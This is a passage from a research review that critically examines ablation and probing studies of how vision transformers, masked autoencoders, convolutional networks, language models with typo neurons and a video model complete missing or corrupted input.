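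These pictures have no missing parts, so the probe tests whether the network links patches that it can see. Linking the visible parts of an object is at most a step towards inferring the hidden part. The index also covers only neighbouring patches. When a mask hides part of an outline, the two visible ends are no longer neighbours, and a head that follows a curve from one patch to the next might not help to bridge the gap. The MAE would be well suited to testing this because it can redraw a masked patch. A researcher could ablate the continuity heads in its encoder, mask a piece of a blob's edge, and see whether the decoder still completes the curve.

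### Neurons that respond to misspelt words

Language models can handle damaged input too. A good model may still answer "cygnet" when asked for the word that means "a youneg s5wan". Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts responsible in ten openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They expected a small set of "typo neurons" to recognise and repair misspellings. A neuron here is a unit in the small network that follows the attention heads in each layer.

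They took definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database, and kept the ones for which each model was most confident of the right word, so accuracy on the clean definitions is 100 per cent by construction. To make the misspelt versions, they inserted a random letter or digit into the word in each definition that mattered most to the answer.

A misspelling also changes how the model reads the word. Language models process text in pieces called tokens. "Young" is a single token, whereas "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg", so a neuron that responds to any broken-up word would look like a typo neuron. Tsuji and colleagues dealt with this by making a third version with correct spelling but the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron $n$ by

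$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on that version. A neuron scores high only if it is more active on misspelt words than on both whole and split ones. This is a careful piece of design, and it removes the most obvious false positives.

They used 100 definitions to pick the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They set these neurons to zero and tested the model on the remaining definitions, then did the same with a random 0.5 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The intact models score 100 on clean definitions.

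| Model | Clean, random neurons removed | Clean, typo neurons removed | Misspelt, intact | Misspelt, random neurons removed | Misspelt, typo neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 93 | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91 | 73 | 69 | 61 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 87 | 90 | 89 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 83 | 94 | 93 | 80 |
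| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99 | 84 | 92 | 91 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 | 86 | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99 | 92 | 95 | 94 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99 | 93 | 96 | 96 | 85 |

Removing typo neurons lowered accuracy on misspelt definitions in every model, by 3 to 23 points, while removing random neurons had little effect except in the smallest Llama model.

Averaged over the ten models, removing the neurons lowered scores by 12.5 points on misspelt definitions and 12.9 on clean ones. Tsuji and colleagues had predicted a marked drop on misspelt input but, wrongly, no effect on clean input. The gap between clean and misspelt input narrowed in six of the ten models and stayed the same in Gemma 2 27B, whereas it should have widened if the neurons repaired misspellings.

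The comparison is slightly biased against their hypothesis, because a clean score that starts at 100 can only go down, whereas on misspelt input a disturbance can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Removing random neurons from Gemma 2 9B, for example, raised its accuracy on misspelt input from 93 to 96. Using the random neurons as a baseline reduces this bias. Relative to that baseline, removing typo neurons did more damage to misspelt than to clean input in four models, equal damage in four and less in two. The difference reached 5 points only in the Qwen models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Those three may contain something closer to a repair mechanism, but the evidence is weak because Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, with random misspellings and a random choice of control neurons. They conclude that typo neurons may serve grammar and word structure in general,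 and the table supports that better than it supports a specialised repair mechanism.

It is also unclear whether a neuron is more active on a misspelt word because it helps to recover the word or because the misspelling has disrupted it. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. They compared 100 definitions on which Gemma recovered from the misspelling with 100 on which it failed. When it recovered, more of the typo neurons were in layers between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network. Ablating only the typo neurons in those layers would be a better test than ablating the whole 0.5 per cent.

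### Heads in language models

Tsuji and colleagues tried the same approach with attention heads, and the results were worse for the idea of specialists. They ranked heads by how much a misspelling made their attention more concentrated or more spread out, then removed the top 1.5 per cent, which was 3 heads in the smallest Gemma model and 22 in the largest. In the largest model, accuracy on clean definitions fell to 69 per cent without the "typo heads" and to 35 per cent without 22 random heads. Removing random heads did more damage in five of the ten models.

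After either removal, all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models answered fewer than one in five clean definitions correctly. With a random 1.5 per cent of its heads removed, Llama 3.2 3B answered one definition with "bridge" followed by a string of "and"s. An ablation this damaging can't reveal much about how a model handles misspellings.

The interpretation changed between versions of the paper, although the numbers stayed the same. In a February 2025 preprint, Tsuji and colleagues concluded that typo heads are less important than other heads in the larger models. In the published version, they conclude that many heads jointly fix misspellings, rather than a particular few. But ablating random heads hurt performance on clean input about as much as on misspelt input, so the damage is not evidence that those heads fix misspellings.

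*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a LessWrong post by someone new to this kind of research, gives a cleaner result. It examines L0H3, a head in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B that moves information between the tokens of a word split into several. The intact model correctly explained "comptuer" as a computer. With L0H3 set to zero, the model explained the word as a verb meaning "to be a part of something". The author found no noticeable effect on text without misspellings, as one would hope if the head is specialised.

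The author then ablated every head in the model in turn, on words whose first two letters were swapped. Only ablating L0H3 had a large effect on the model's preference for the correct word over a repetition of the misspelt one. An earlier attempt, which used average prediction error over the whole text, had made several other heads look important as well.

This evidence comes from an informal write-up on one small model, and the test words had little context around them. Given a full sentence, the model might recover the word in another way. The author also notes that another head may have compensated for an ablated one and so escaped notice. L0H3 joins the pieces of any word that the model has to read in parts, including correctly spelt rare words, so its function isn't specific to repairing misspellings.

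Neither source has data on deleted letters, which would be closest to the missing input that concerns vision researchers. Tsuji and colleagues only inserted characters, reasoning that the type of error makes little difference. The forum post used swapped letters, partly because a swap keeps every letter of the original. The input "youneg" contains all of "young", so a model could succeed by ignoring the extra letter. These experiments test whether a model can recover a word from corrupted input, which is related to completion but easier to do without filling anything in.

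### Few parts, or few parts tested

The heads with the clearest roles in this work sit early in the network and join neighbouring pieces. Continuity heads link patches along an outline, and L0H3 in Llama links the fragments of a word. Tartaglini and Lepori note the similarity and suggest that vision researchers borrow from studies of how language models assemble words from tokens. A network plausibly has to join the visible pieces before it can infer what lies between them, so ablating these heads could well impair completion.

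To establish that a few components fill in missing input, though, a researcher would have to show that removing them breaks completion without harming the processing of intact input, and that the other components contribute little. Only the forum post comes close to showing the first, and it does so for misspellings. The second has had even less attention. Apart from the forum post, all of this work ranked components by how they respond to certain inputs and then ablated from the top of the list. Such a ranking is a poor guide to what a component does. BEiT's L0H9 had a weak push but a large effect, while the typo heads had high scores but often mattered less than heads picked at random. The method also produces a short list no matter how many components contribute. Li and colleagues also removed top-ranked heads from an MAE's decoder, in groups of up to 32. But they had ranked all 128 heads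 by swapping each one's activations between inputs, which tests a head's effect and not just its response.

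## The case that completion is spread over many parts

Many heads may each supply a little of the information that a completion needs, rather than specialist heads supplying it. If so, researchers who studied only the top-ranked heads would miss much of the process. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for vision transformers in general: if heads share the work, studying them one at a time may never explain it. The most direct evidence on completion comes from Li and colleagues, who removed heads from an MAE's decoder singly and in groups, compared which heads mattered in different tasks, and exchanged whole encoders and decoders between two networks.

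### Distant parts of the picture change what fills the gap

Li and colleagues first tested whether the pixels next to a gap determine how the MAE fills it in. In one test they arranged dots in mirror-image pairs and masked one dot. They then moved its visible partner 6 or 12 pixels in either direction along the axis of symmetry, while keeping everything near the mask the same. The reconstructed dot moved with its partner. It became weaker when they removed the partner, and also when they kept the partner but disrupted the symmetry of the surrounding dots. So the MAE was probably doing more than copying a dot from the mirrored position.

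In another test, the researchers masked one segment of a contour made of separate segments, left its two neighbours alone and rotated five more distant segments by 15 to 90 degrees. The MAE drew a fairly coherent piece of contour in the gap when the distant segments were aligned, but often drew something fainter or more smeared when they were rotated. However, when the researchers cut up to 12 extra openings into the distant part of an irregular outline, the MAE still completed the gap, and the quality didn't simply fall as the number of openings rose.

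These results come from example pictures, without measurements of how large or consistent the effects are. They also don't show how many attention heads are involved, because a single head can gather information from the whole image. But they make it unlikely that heads linking neighbouring patches along an outline, like the continuity heads that Tartaglini and Lepori found, explain every kind of completion, since no outline joins a dot to its partner.

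### Removing up to a quarter of the decoder's heads

For the main ablation, Li and colleagues used an MAE they had trained further on natural photographs. Each test picture had a version with aligned contour segments and a version with the alignment disrupted. They ranked the decoder's 128 heads on 24 pictures by moving one head's activity at a time from one version to the other. A head ranked high if moving its activity from the aligned version to the disrupted one reduced the error on the disrupted version, and moving it the other way increased the error on the aligned version.

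They then kept the ranking fixed and set heads to zero from the highest-ranked down, using 40 new pictures. New pictures were important because a head that ranked high by luck on the first 24 would have no advantage on these.

The intact network's error in the masked patch, multiplied by 1,000, was 55.96 on aligned pictures and 81.69 on disrupted ones. The gap between them, 25.73, is what the network gains from having the segments in line. If $E_k$ is the error on aligned pictures after removing the top $k$ heads, the share of this gap that the removal closes is

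$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{E_k - 55.96}{81.69 - 55.96}$$

| Heads removed | Error (× 10⁻³) | Share of the gap closed | Average rise per extra head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.96 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 60.37 | 17% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 70.15 | 55% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 74.41 | 72% | 1.1 |
| 16 | 77.34 | 83% | 0.4 |
| 24 | 79.02 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 32 | 80.68 | 96% | 0.2 |

The third row gives some support to the view that completion depends mainly on a few heads. Removing four heads, 3 per cent of the decoder's heads, closes more than half the gap. Removing the next 28 adds only another 41 points.

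Someone who thinks that the work is spread out can point to the same figures. The top head accounts for only 17 per cent. With the top four gone, the network still keeps almost half of what it gained from the alignment, and the error goes on creeping up until a quarter of the heads are missing. (The last few steps are small compared with the standard errors of about 2.7 on the total rise, so the end of the curve may be flatter than it looks.)

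The shape of the curve doesn't show whether completion is spread over many heads. Li and colleagues removed the heads in order of estimated importance, so the curve would start steeply even if importance declined gradually down the list. The flat end is also ambiguous, because after 16 removals the network has little performance left to lose, and a head that would have mattered a great deal in the intact network may seem to add almost nothing. The figure of 0.2 per head for the last 16 heads is therefore a poor estimate of what those heads normally contribute.

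A better test would be to keep the top eight heads and remove the next 24. If a few heads fill in most of the missing input, the error should stay near 56. If it rises most of the way to 82, many heads contribute and the top eight are not enough on their own.

The upper end of the gap, an error of 81.69, is what the intact network produces when the segments are out of line. Larger errors are possible, and an ablated network could reach 81.69 in other ways, such as by drawing a smear or leaving the patch nearly blank. So closing 96 per cent of the gap doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the completion has gone. The intact network also wasn't especially good at the task, since alignment reduced its error by only about 31 per cent.

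Above all, the damage may have little to do with contours, because removing these heads may impair reconstruction in general. It would have helped to know the error on the contour pictures after removing the same number of random heads, which Li and colleagues don't report, and the error on the disrupted pictures after removing the top 32 heads. If the error rose by 25 on the disrupted pictures too, the heads would be important for drawing any picture, whether or not the segments line up.

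### Different heads for different tasks

If a small set of heads handled completion in general, the same heads should matter whatever the network has to complete. Li and colleagues tested this by removing each of the 128 heads individually and measuring the effect in three tasks, including the contour task with the same 40 pictures.

The second used 16 Kanizsa figures with the notches cut so that the sides of the illusory square bend inwards or outwards. They scored the reconstructions in three ways. The first, boundary F1, combines precision $P$, the share of drawn edge pixels that lie within two pixels of the expected boundary, with recall $R$, the share of the expected boundary that has a drawn edge within two pixels:

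$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Boundary distance is the average distance between drawn and expected edges, measured in both directions. Edge strength is how sharply the brightness changes across the expected boundary.

The third task set two cues against each other, using shapes adapted from *Differentiating Global and Local Contour Completion Using a Dot Localization Paradigm* (Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman, 2016). One shape is a cross with an arm hidden. The nearby edges suggest a straight side across the gap, while the symmetry of the whole suggests a fourth arm. In *Local and Global Amodal Completion*, Carrigan and Kellman (2016) propose that in such cases people may use one process to join local contours and another to recognise the whole object from partial information. Li and colleagues measured how far removing a head shifted the MAE away from drawing the arm.

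The head rankings from F1 and distance, the two measures of where the Kanizsa boundary lay, had a correlation of 0.924 and shared 15 of their top 16 heads. The largest effects were in the last two of the decoder's eight layers. But the contour ranking shared none of its top 16 heads with either of them, and its correlations with them were slightly negative (−0.215 and −0.258). It shared two of its top 16 with the ranking for the hidden arm, with a correlation of 0.102.

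Two sets of 16 heads chosen at random from 128 would share two on average, and would share none about one time in ten, so an overlap of zero suggests only that the contour and Kanizsa rankings are roughly unrelated. That still counts against the idea of one small set of completion heads, but not against the idea that each task has its own small set. The low overlap between the contour and hidden-arm rankings would also fit a network with separate local and global processes, like those Carrigan and Kellman propose for people.

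We would want to know how reliable the rankings are before accepting either interpretation. If the measured effect of removing one head is mostly noise, a ranking based on it won't agree with any other ranking, even if the same heads do both jobs. Li and colleagues could check this by ranking the heads separately on each half of the contour pictures and comparing the results. The correlation of 0.924 doesn't show that the rankings are reliable, because F1 and distance are both computed from the same detected edges in the same reconstructions.

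The choice of score also affects the rankings. Edge strength and F1 were computed on the same Kanizsa reconstructions, yet their rankings had a correlation of only 0.278. A head might make a boundary fainter without moving it, which would lower edge strength but could leave F1 unchanged. The contour task uses pixel error and the Kanizsa rankings in question use edge position, so some of the disagreement between tasks may come from the difference in scores.

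For the Kanizsa figures, Li and colleagues included a random control. They removed heads cumulatively in ranked order and compared the result with 20 random orders. The ranked removals generally did more damage. However, they ranked and tested the heads on the same 16 figures, so a head that happened to matter for those particular figures would get a high rank, and removing it would then appear to confirm the ranking. The contour experiment has separate test pictures but no random control. An experiment with both would take little extra work.

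All of these ablations used a single trained network. In a network from another training run, completion might depend on different heads, or on fewer of them.

### Training on images without global structure

Li and colleagues also asked whether an MAE's completions depend on the images it is trained on. They continued training two copies of one pretrained MAE for 500 passes through 100,000 images. They trained one copy on natural photographs and the other on "texforms" of the same photographs, which keep much of the local texture but scramble the arrangement of the parts. They later used these two networks for the swaps.

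The texforms were made using the method from *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023). The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until an image-recognition network responds with the same mixture of features as it does to the original photograph. This matches which features occur together but not where they occur, so a texform of a dog might contain fur and an eye but nothing shaped like a dog.

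The texform network did worse than the natural-image network on 20 Kanizsa figures. Its average F1 was 0.263, compared with 0.516, and its edge strength was 0.043, compared with 0.152. On the cross, the natural-image network's output was much closer to the cross with a fourth arm (an error of 0.073) than to the straight side (0.269). The texform network's output was much closer to the straight side (0.007) than to the cross with a fourth arm (0.247).

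An error of 0.007 is very low, so texform training must have changed what the network drew rather than ruined its ability to draw. It is less clear that the network was continuing the edge. The straight-sided version has background where the arm would be, so a network that spread the surrounding background into the gap could score almost as well.

The second shape, a circle with lobes, shows why the natural-image copy was a necessary control. The original MAE was somewhat closer to the symmetrical completion, with an error of 0.050 against it and 0.074 against the local completion, a smooth circle. After more training on natural photographs, it had almost no preference (0.067 and 0.062). Some of the shift must therefore come from further training on these 100,000 images and not from scrambling them. Texform training moved the network much further towards the local completion, with errors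 of 0.122 against the symmetrical version and 0.022 against the smooth circle.

### Swapping encoders and decoders

Having two networks with opposite behaviour on the cross, Li and colleagues joined the encoder of each to the decoder of the other. They scored every combination on 72 versions of the cross by

$$P = \frac{\text{MSE}_L - \text{MSE}_G}{\text{MSE}_L + \text{MSE}_G}$$

where $\text{MSE}_L$ is the squared error against the straight-sided, local completion and $\text{MSE}_G$ is the error against the global one with the fourth arm. They measured both only where the two versions differ. A score of +1 means that the network drew the arm, −1 means that it left the arm out, and 0 means that its output was equally far from both.

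| | Natural-image decoder | Texform decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-image encoder | +0.831 | −0.589 |
| Texform encoder | −0.974 | −0.953 |

Only the matched natural-image pair generally drew the arm. Replacing either half generally removed it, although the natural-image encoder with the texform decoder left a faint arm in the published example. This suggests that global completion depends on both halves of the network, but it gives limited support to the distributed view, because every picture passes through the encoder and then the decoder, and a fault in either could spoil the result. The swaps also can't show whether many heads or only two or three do the work within each half.

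The swapped halves may also be incompatible. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that connecting part of one network directly to part of another can fail even when the two networks are identical except for the order of their neurons, because the second part receives the information at the wrong inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that incompatibility could explain part of their result. Their two networks started from the same weights, which should have kept the neurons in much the same order, but 500 passes of separate training could have changed what those neurons encode.

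The scores provide some evidence against a complete mismatch between encoder and decoder. A decoder that could extract nothing from its input would presumably produce grey or noise, and mid-grey would score 0 on a black-and-white picture. The texform encoder with the natural-image decoder averaged −0.974, with a standard deviation of only 0.018 across the 72 versions. At that score, the error against the four-armed cross is about 76 times the error against the straight-sided one. Half of the versions reversed black and white, so the decoder must have read at least the background colour correctly. It may still have failed to read any information the encoder provided about the other three arms, which it needed to produce the four-armed cross.

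The usual remedy is to train a small "stitching" layer between the two parts, which translates one network's activations into the form the other uses. Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. But even if a stitching layer restored the fourth arm, the result would be hard to interpret. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that such layers sometimes worked surprisingly well between very different stages of two networks. They suspect that the layer can supply some other input that happens to produce the right output, without recovering what the receiving network normally gets.

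A simpler control would be to train a second network on the same natural images with a different random seed, then swap halves between the two networks. A score that stayed near +0.83 would suggest that the texform swaps failed for lack of global information, while a sharp fall would suggest that halves from separately trained networks are incompatible.

### What the encoder may have done already

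The head ablations covered only the decoder. The encoder of this MAE has another 144 heads, so the 32 decoder heads removed are only about 12 per cent of the network's heads. If the encoder has already computed how the visible pieces fit together, the decoder heads may mainly move that result to the right place.

Fu, Lian and colleagues (2024) argue for a similar view in *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders*. In an ordinary MAE decoder, a hidden patch can draw on the visible patches and on the other hidden patches. Fu and colleagues measured far more attention to the visible ones (1.42 compared with 0.39), then trained a version, CrossMAE, in which hidden patches can't exchange information. It still produced coherent pictures. On ImageNet, a base-size CrossMAE encoder reached 83.7 per cent accuracy after further training on labelled images, compared with 83.3 for the ordinary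 MAE. They conclude that the encoder builds a representation of the whole image and that the decoder only reads it out. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) describes the roles of the encoder and decoder in much the same way.

CrossMAE shows that hidden patches don't need to attend to each other, but it doesn't show that the encoder does all the combining. Each hidden patch can still attend to every visible patch through up to 12 decoder layers, and the combining could happen there. CrossMAE is also not an ablation of an ordinary MAE, since a network trained without links between hidden patches may learn to do more in its encoder. The decoder's readout is fairly complex. When Fu and colleagues separated the decoder layers' contributions to the final image, they found that different layers added different parts, with most of the detail arriving late.

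Other evidence suggests that an MAE's encoder does represent global arrangement. Wen and colleagues gave networks three images, a photograph and two scrambled versions of it, and checked whether the photograph's features were the odd ones out. An MAE succeeded 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for people, who saw the images for 0.8 seconds, and 69.4 per cent for a standard convolutional network. But none of these images had a part missing, and a network could pass by detecting a small artefact of the scrambling.

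Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, came closer to examining completion. They coloured an image according to the activity of a selected attention head in an MAE, and the Kanizsa triangle stood out from its surroundings only when the notched discs lined up. The later MAE study includes a similar picture, in which an encoder head at one point on a broken line attends to other pieces along the same path. Li and colleagues call this a candidate, because a head can attend to aligned pieces without affecting the decoder's output. They could test whether it does by removing encoder heads in the same way, using the 40 contour pictures and the error score they already have.

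## Whether the measured response is completion at all

An ablation produces a ranking of components whether or not the network completes anything. If a network recognises a half-hidden cup from its handle, removing the network's parts one at a time will reveal those that detect handles. Finding them does not show where the network infers the hidden half, which it may never do. Researchers therefore need evidence that the intact network completes its input before they try to locate the completion.

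Ablation studies have mostly used four measures of completion: the class label a network gives an incomplete figure, the similarity between its internal activity for incomplete and complete figures, the pixels it generates in the gap, and the output of a probe trained to decode the hidden content from its activations. A network can score well on any of these without filling in the missing input.

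### Correct labels from visible parts

*Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues, 2018) describes a photograph of a lion behind thin cage bars. VGG-19, a convolutional network, gave "lion" a probability of 0.777. When four wider black bars covered more of the animal, the probability fell to 0.002. Plenty of the lion is visible between the thin bars, so the high probability isn't evidence of completion. Nor is the drop strong evidence against it, since a network might infer some of the missing outline and still fail to name the animal.

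The same problem affects simpler shapes. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) took networks that had learned from complete polygons and tested how well they classified polygons with more and more of their edges removed. The group concluded that the networks showed no closure by this measure. But the networks might have failed simply because the broken polygons looked unlike anything in their training.

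Baker and colleagues examined which parts of the picture determined the label. They used Kanizsa squares with sides that bow outwards ("fat") or inwards ("thin"). They kept AlexNet's existing features and trained only a new final unit, on 22,000 pictures in which a real curved line joined the discs. The network misclassified 2.7 per cent of new pictures of this kind.

They then added random pixel noise to the figures and lowered the contrast until the network answered correctly about 75 per cent of the time. They ran 100,000 trials with real lines between the discs and another 100,000 without. Across the trials, they correlated the brightness of each noise pixel with the strength of the network's response. If the network uses a region of the picture, random brightness changes there should affect its answers.

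With real lines, noise along the lines and noise around the discs both affected AlexNet's answer. Without the lines, only noise around the discs affected it. In an earlier experiment with people, noise in the empty region between the discs also had an effect. AlexNet could use the direction of the notches to answer, without any contour.

The training makes this result more convincing. The final unit had learned from pictures with useful lines between the discs, and it responded to noise there when the lines were present. If AlexNet had produced something like those lines from the discs alone, noise in the same place should probably have affected the unit's response again.

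Correlating pixels one at a time assumes that their effects add up, which isn't true of a deep network, although Baker and colleagues say that preliminary analyses without this assumption gave similar results. The people saw each figure for only half a second and might have relied on the discs too if they'd had more time. Baker and colleagues think this unlikely. They also leave open the possibility that networks complete shapes behind occluders but don't produce illusory contours.

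If a researcher ablated AlexNet's filters and scored its labels on the illusory figures, removing the filters that detect the direction of a notch would probably lower the score most. The researcher could easily mistake them for the filters that complete the square. Pang and colleagues' outward-facing discs are a useful control for this.

### Similar activity inside the network

A researcher can avoid labels by comparing a network's internal activity for different figures. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Closure*, began by repeating an earlier experiment that had found closure in Inception, a convolutional network trained on photographs. The pictures show a complete triangle, its three corners with the middle of each side missing ("aligned"), or the same corners each turned in place ("disordered"). The closure score is

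$$C = s(\text{aligned}, \text{complete}) - s(\text{disordered}, \text{complete})$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity have the same proportions. A positive score means that the aligned corners produce activity more like that for the whole triangle. The complete triangle has a different orientation from the fragments, so the aligned corners don't simply cover more of the same pixels.

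All three figures contain three corners, but the corners point away from the centre only in the aligned fragments and the complete triangle. A network that responded only to this arrangement, and not to the missing sides, would still get a positive score. Rotating the complete triangle doesn't remove the problem, because its corners still point outwards.

The score also rises with the length of the visible edges. Each side is 116 pixels long, and each corner shows between 3 and 29 pixels of it, so the score tends to be highest when half of every side is visible. This fits completion, which is also easier for people when the gaps are smaller, but it fits a comparison of the visible edges equally well. In the original experiment, even an untrained Inception had a weak closure effect, while one trained on white noise had none. So part of the score can come from a convolutional network's architecture,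 without any training.

One way to control for the shared corners would be to compare the fragments with two complete figures that have the same corners, a triangle with straight sides and a version with a dent in the middle of each side. If the activity for the fragments was closer to that for the straight-sided triangle, the corners couldn't explain the difference, although a general preference for smooth outlines might.

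Zhang and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks and added a second measure, adapted from *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). It starts with two pictures that each contain two corners of a square and differ in one of them. Adding the same two extra corners to both pictures turns one into a square with gaps and leaves the other misaligned. If $D$ is the distance between the network's activity for the two pictures, the configural score is

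$$CE = \frac{D_{\text{four corners}} - D_{\text{two corners}}}{D_{\text{four corners}} + D_{\text{two corners}}}$$

A positive score means that adding identical parts made the pictures easier to tell apart, presumably because one picture now forms a whole. Zhang and colleagues repeated this test with notched discs instead of corners. The table gives each network's largest average configural score where they state it.

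| Network | Closure score, triangles | Configural score, squares with gaps | Configural score, Kanizsa squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clear effect | Positive, smaller | 0.034 |
| EfficientNet B0 | Clear effect | Positive, smaller | Negative |
| Inception V3 | Clear effect | Positive, smaller | Negative |
| ShuffleNet V2 | Clear effect | Positive, smaller | Negative |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | Clear effect | Negative | Negative |
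| AlexNet | Near zero | 0.042 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-50 | Near zero | 0.376 | 0.156 |
| DenseNet-121 | Near zero | 0.455 | 0.210 |
| MobileNet V3 | Near zero | 0.405 | 0.321 |

(The text counts AlexNet among the networks with larger scores on squares with gaps, so 0.042 may be a misprint.)

The five networks with a clear closure effect on triangles all have weaker configural scores on squares than the four without one. If both measures detected completion, at least some networks should do well on both. The measures use different shapes as well as different formulas, but it would be odd for a network to complete triangles and not squares.

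Zhang and colleagues conclude that VGG16 and DenseNet-121 show closure consistently, but this depends on counting very small effects. For each extra pixel of visible edge, DenseNet-121's closure score on triangles rose by 0.0006, compared with more than 0.0030 in the five networks with a clear effect. VGG16's best score on Kanizsa squares was only 0.034. With Kanizsa triangles, the effects on the closure score were negligible in every network.

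*Finding Closure* (Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues, 2025), the published version, has the same main finding as the preprint. However, it compares only what networks and people can do, whereas the preprint's question was whether networks rely on a mechanism similar to the human one. The change is sensible, and it matters here because ablation is an attempt to find the mechanism.

*What do we see behind an occluder?*, by Cherian and Arun (2024), uses pairs of partly hidden shapes whose outlines are identical up to the occluder but whose hidden parts have been exchanged. This let the researchers compare each occluded shape with a completion that fits the visible part and one that doesn't. People's search times matched the fitting completions better. Networks trained to classify objects showed a similar pattern for simple shapes, but not for complex ones. This control makes the activity comparison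 better evidence than the triangle test because the comparison depends on what lies behind the occluder.

*MindSet*, a toolbox of test images by Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), offers another control. It contains whole shapes, partly covered shapes, and "notched" shapes with a piece cut out where the cover would have been. The notched and covered shapes have similar visible features, but people complete only the covered ones. If a network also completes shapes, its response to the whole shape should be closer to its response to the covered shape than to its response to the notched one.

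VGG16 has done poorly on tests of this general kind, despite its apparent success in the triangle experiment. *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested a visual search model built on VGG16 on four standard tasks from research on human amodal completion. Neither the feedforward model nor a fine-tuned version with a recurrent layer completed the hidden objects automatically. Researchers therefore can't assume that a network completes objects just because it has recurrent connections, though other kinds of recurrence might still produce completion.

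### Pictures of the gap, and pictures of activity

Reconstruction measures completion more directly than labels or whole-picture comparisons do, because the output concerns the missing region itself. But a network can often fill a hole by extending the texture around it, so the later MAE study by Li and colleagues altered distant parts of the picture. When several completions are possible, squared error also favors a blurred average of them, which may bear little resemblance to any one object.

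Li and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside an MAE and produced the coloured pictures of an attention head's activity in which the Kanizsa triangle stood out. In another picture, a row of separate dots formed a curve, and activity in the blank spaces between the dots resembled activity at the dots.

These pictures are useful because they show activity where there is no visible contour, whereas the closure score mixes the gap with everything else. They also use the same colour scheme across images, so the aligned and misaligned discs can be compared. But Li and colleagues don't report how large the effect is or how often it occurs, and they chose which head to show.

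A head that gathers information about nearby objects could also give the whole interior of the triangle one colour, since all three notches face it. This kind of grouping wouldn't require the head to represent the triangle's missing edges. Li and colleagues describe the link they found between sensitivity to global structure and these human-like responses as correlational.

### What a video model keeps of a hidden ball

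*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) has the most careful comparison of measures. Xie and Alanwar studied V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder turns small pieces of video into features and whose predictor fills in the features of hidden pieces. They tested whether the predictor still represents a ball that has disappeared from view. This differs slightly from completing a shape, because the ball was visible earlier, but Peters and Kriegeskorte include cases in which short-term memory supplies the hidden part of an object.

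In the main test, a textured ball moves across the picture. At a chosen frame it either continues or vanishes, and the two versions of the video differ only in the strip along its path. Xie and Alanwar hide the strip from that frame onwards, so the model gets identical input in both cases. The predictor fills in features for the strip. The researchers then run the encoder on each full video and check which version's features at the ball's expected position are closer to the prediction.

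This gives a choice between "present" and "absent" at each step of about 0.27 seconds, across 60 scenes. Guessing would produce "present" half the time, but a model with no memory of the ball would probably fill the strip with background, which is closer to "absent". Xie and Alanwar therefore compare the score with a control in which no ball ever appeared.

In the ViT-H version, the prediction was closer to "present" in 92 per cent of scenes at the first step and in none at the second. The control scored 30 per cent and zero. For a stationary ball, the "present" prediction lasted longer, averaging 41 per cent from 0.53 seconds onwards, compared with at most 7 per cent for the control. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97 to 98 per cent, so even a near-perfect score for a stationary ball could come from copying. This is a good reason to test a moving ball too.

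The choice between two answers can also hide a weaker response. Xie and Alanwar therefore calculate

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1}$$

where $\hat z$ is the prediction and the other two terms are the features from the full videos. Zero means that the prediction is equally far from both, and a positive value means that it is closer to "present". At the second step, $e$ was −0.030 with the ball and −0.094 in the control. The prediction still contained some trace of the ball, although every scene counted as "absent". In an ablation, the yes-or-no score would stay at zero even if removing a component wiped out that trace.

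The result also depends on how much of the surrounding video the model receives. When Xie and Alanwar hid a random 90 per cent of the remaining context, as in the model's original training, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two model sizes still lost it quickly. When most of the frame is visible, the predictor may be able to fill the strip from the rest of the same frame, without using earlier ones.

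Probe results looked very different. A classifier trained on the encoder's features detected a visible ball perfectly. After a box closed over the ball, probes could still identify the box's contents from the encoder's features with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy for the rest of the 3.5-second period. But the encoder processes all the frames in a clip together, so its features for the closed box can include information from frames in which the ball was visible.

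Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. The probe detected the ball in only 2 per cent of scenes about half a second after the box closed, and in none after that. But a new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished these scenes from the controls with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy. The output evidently contained information about what had happened earlier, but not the feature that normally indicates a ball at that position.

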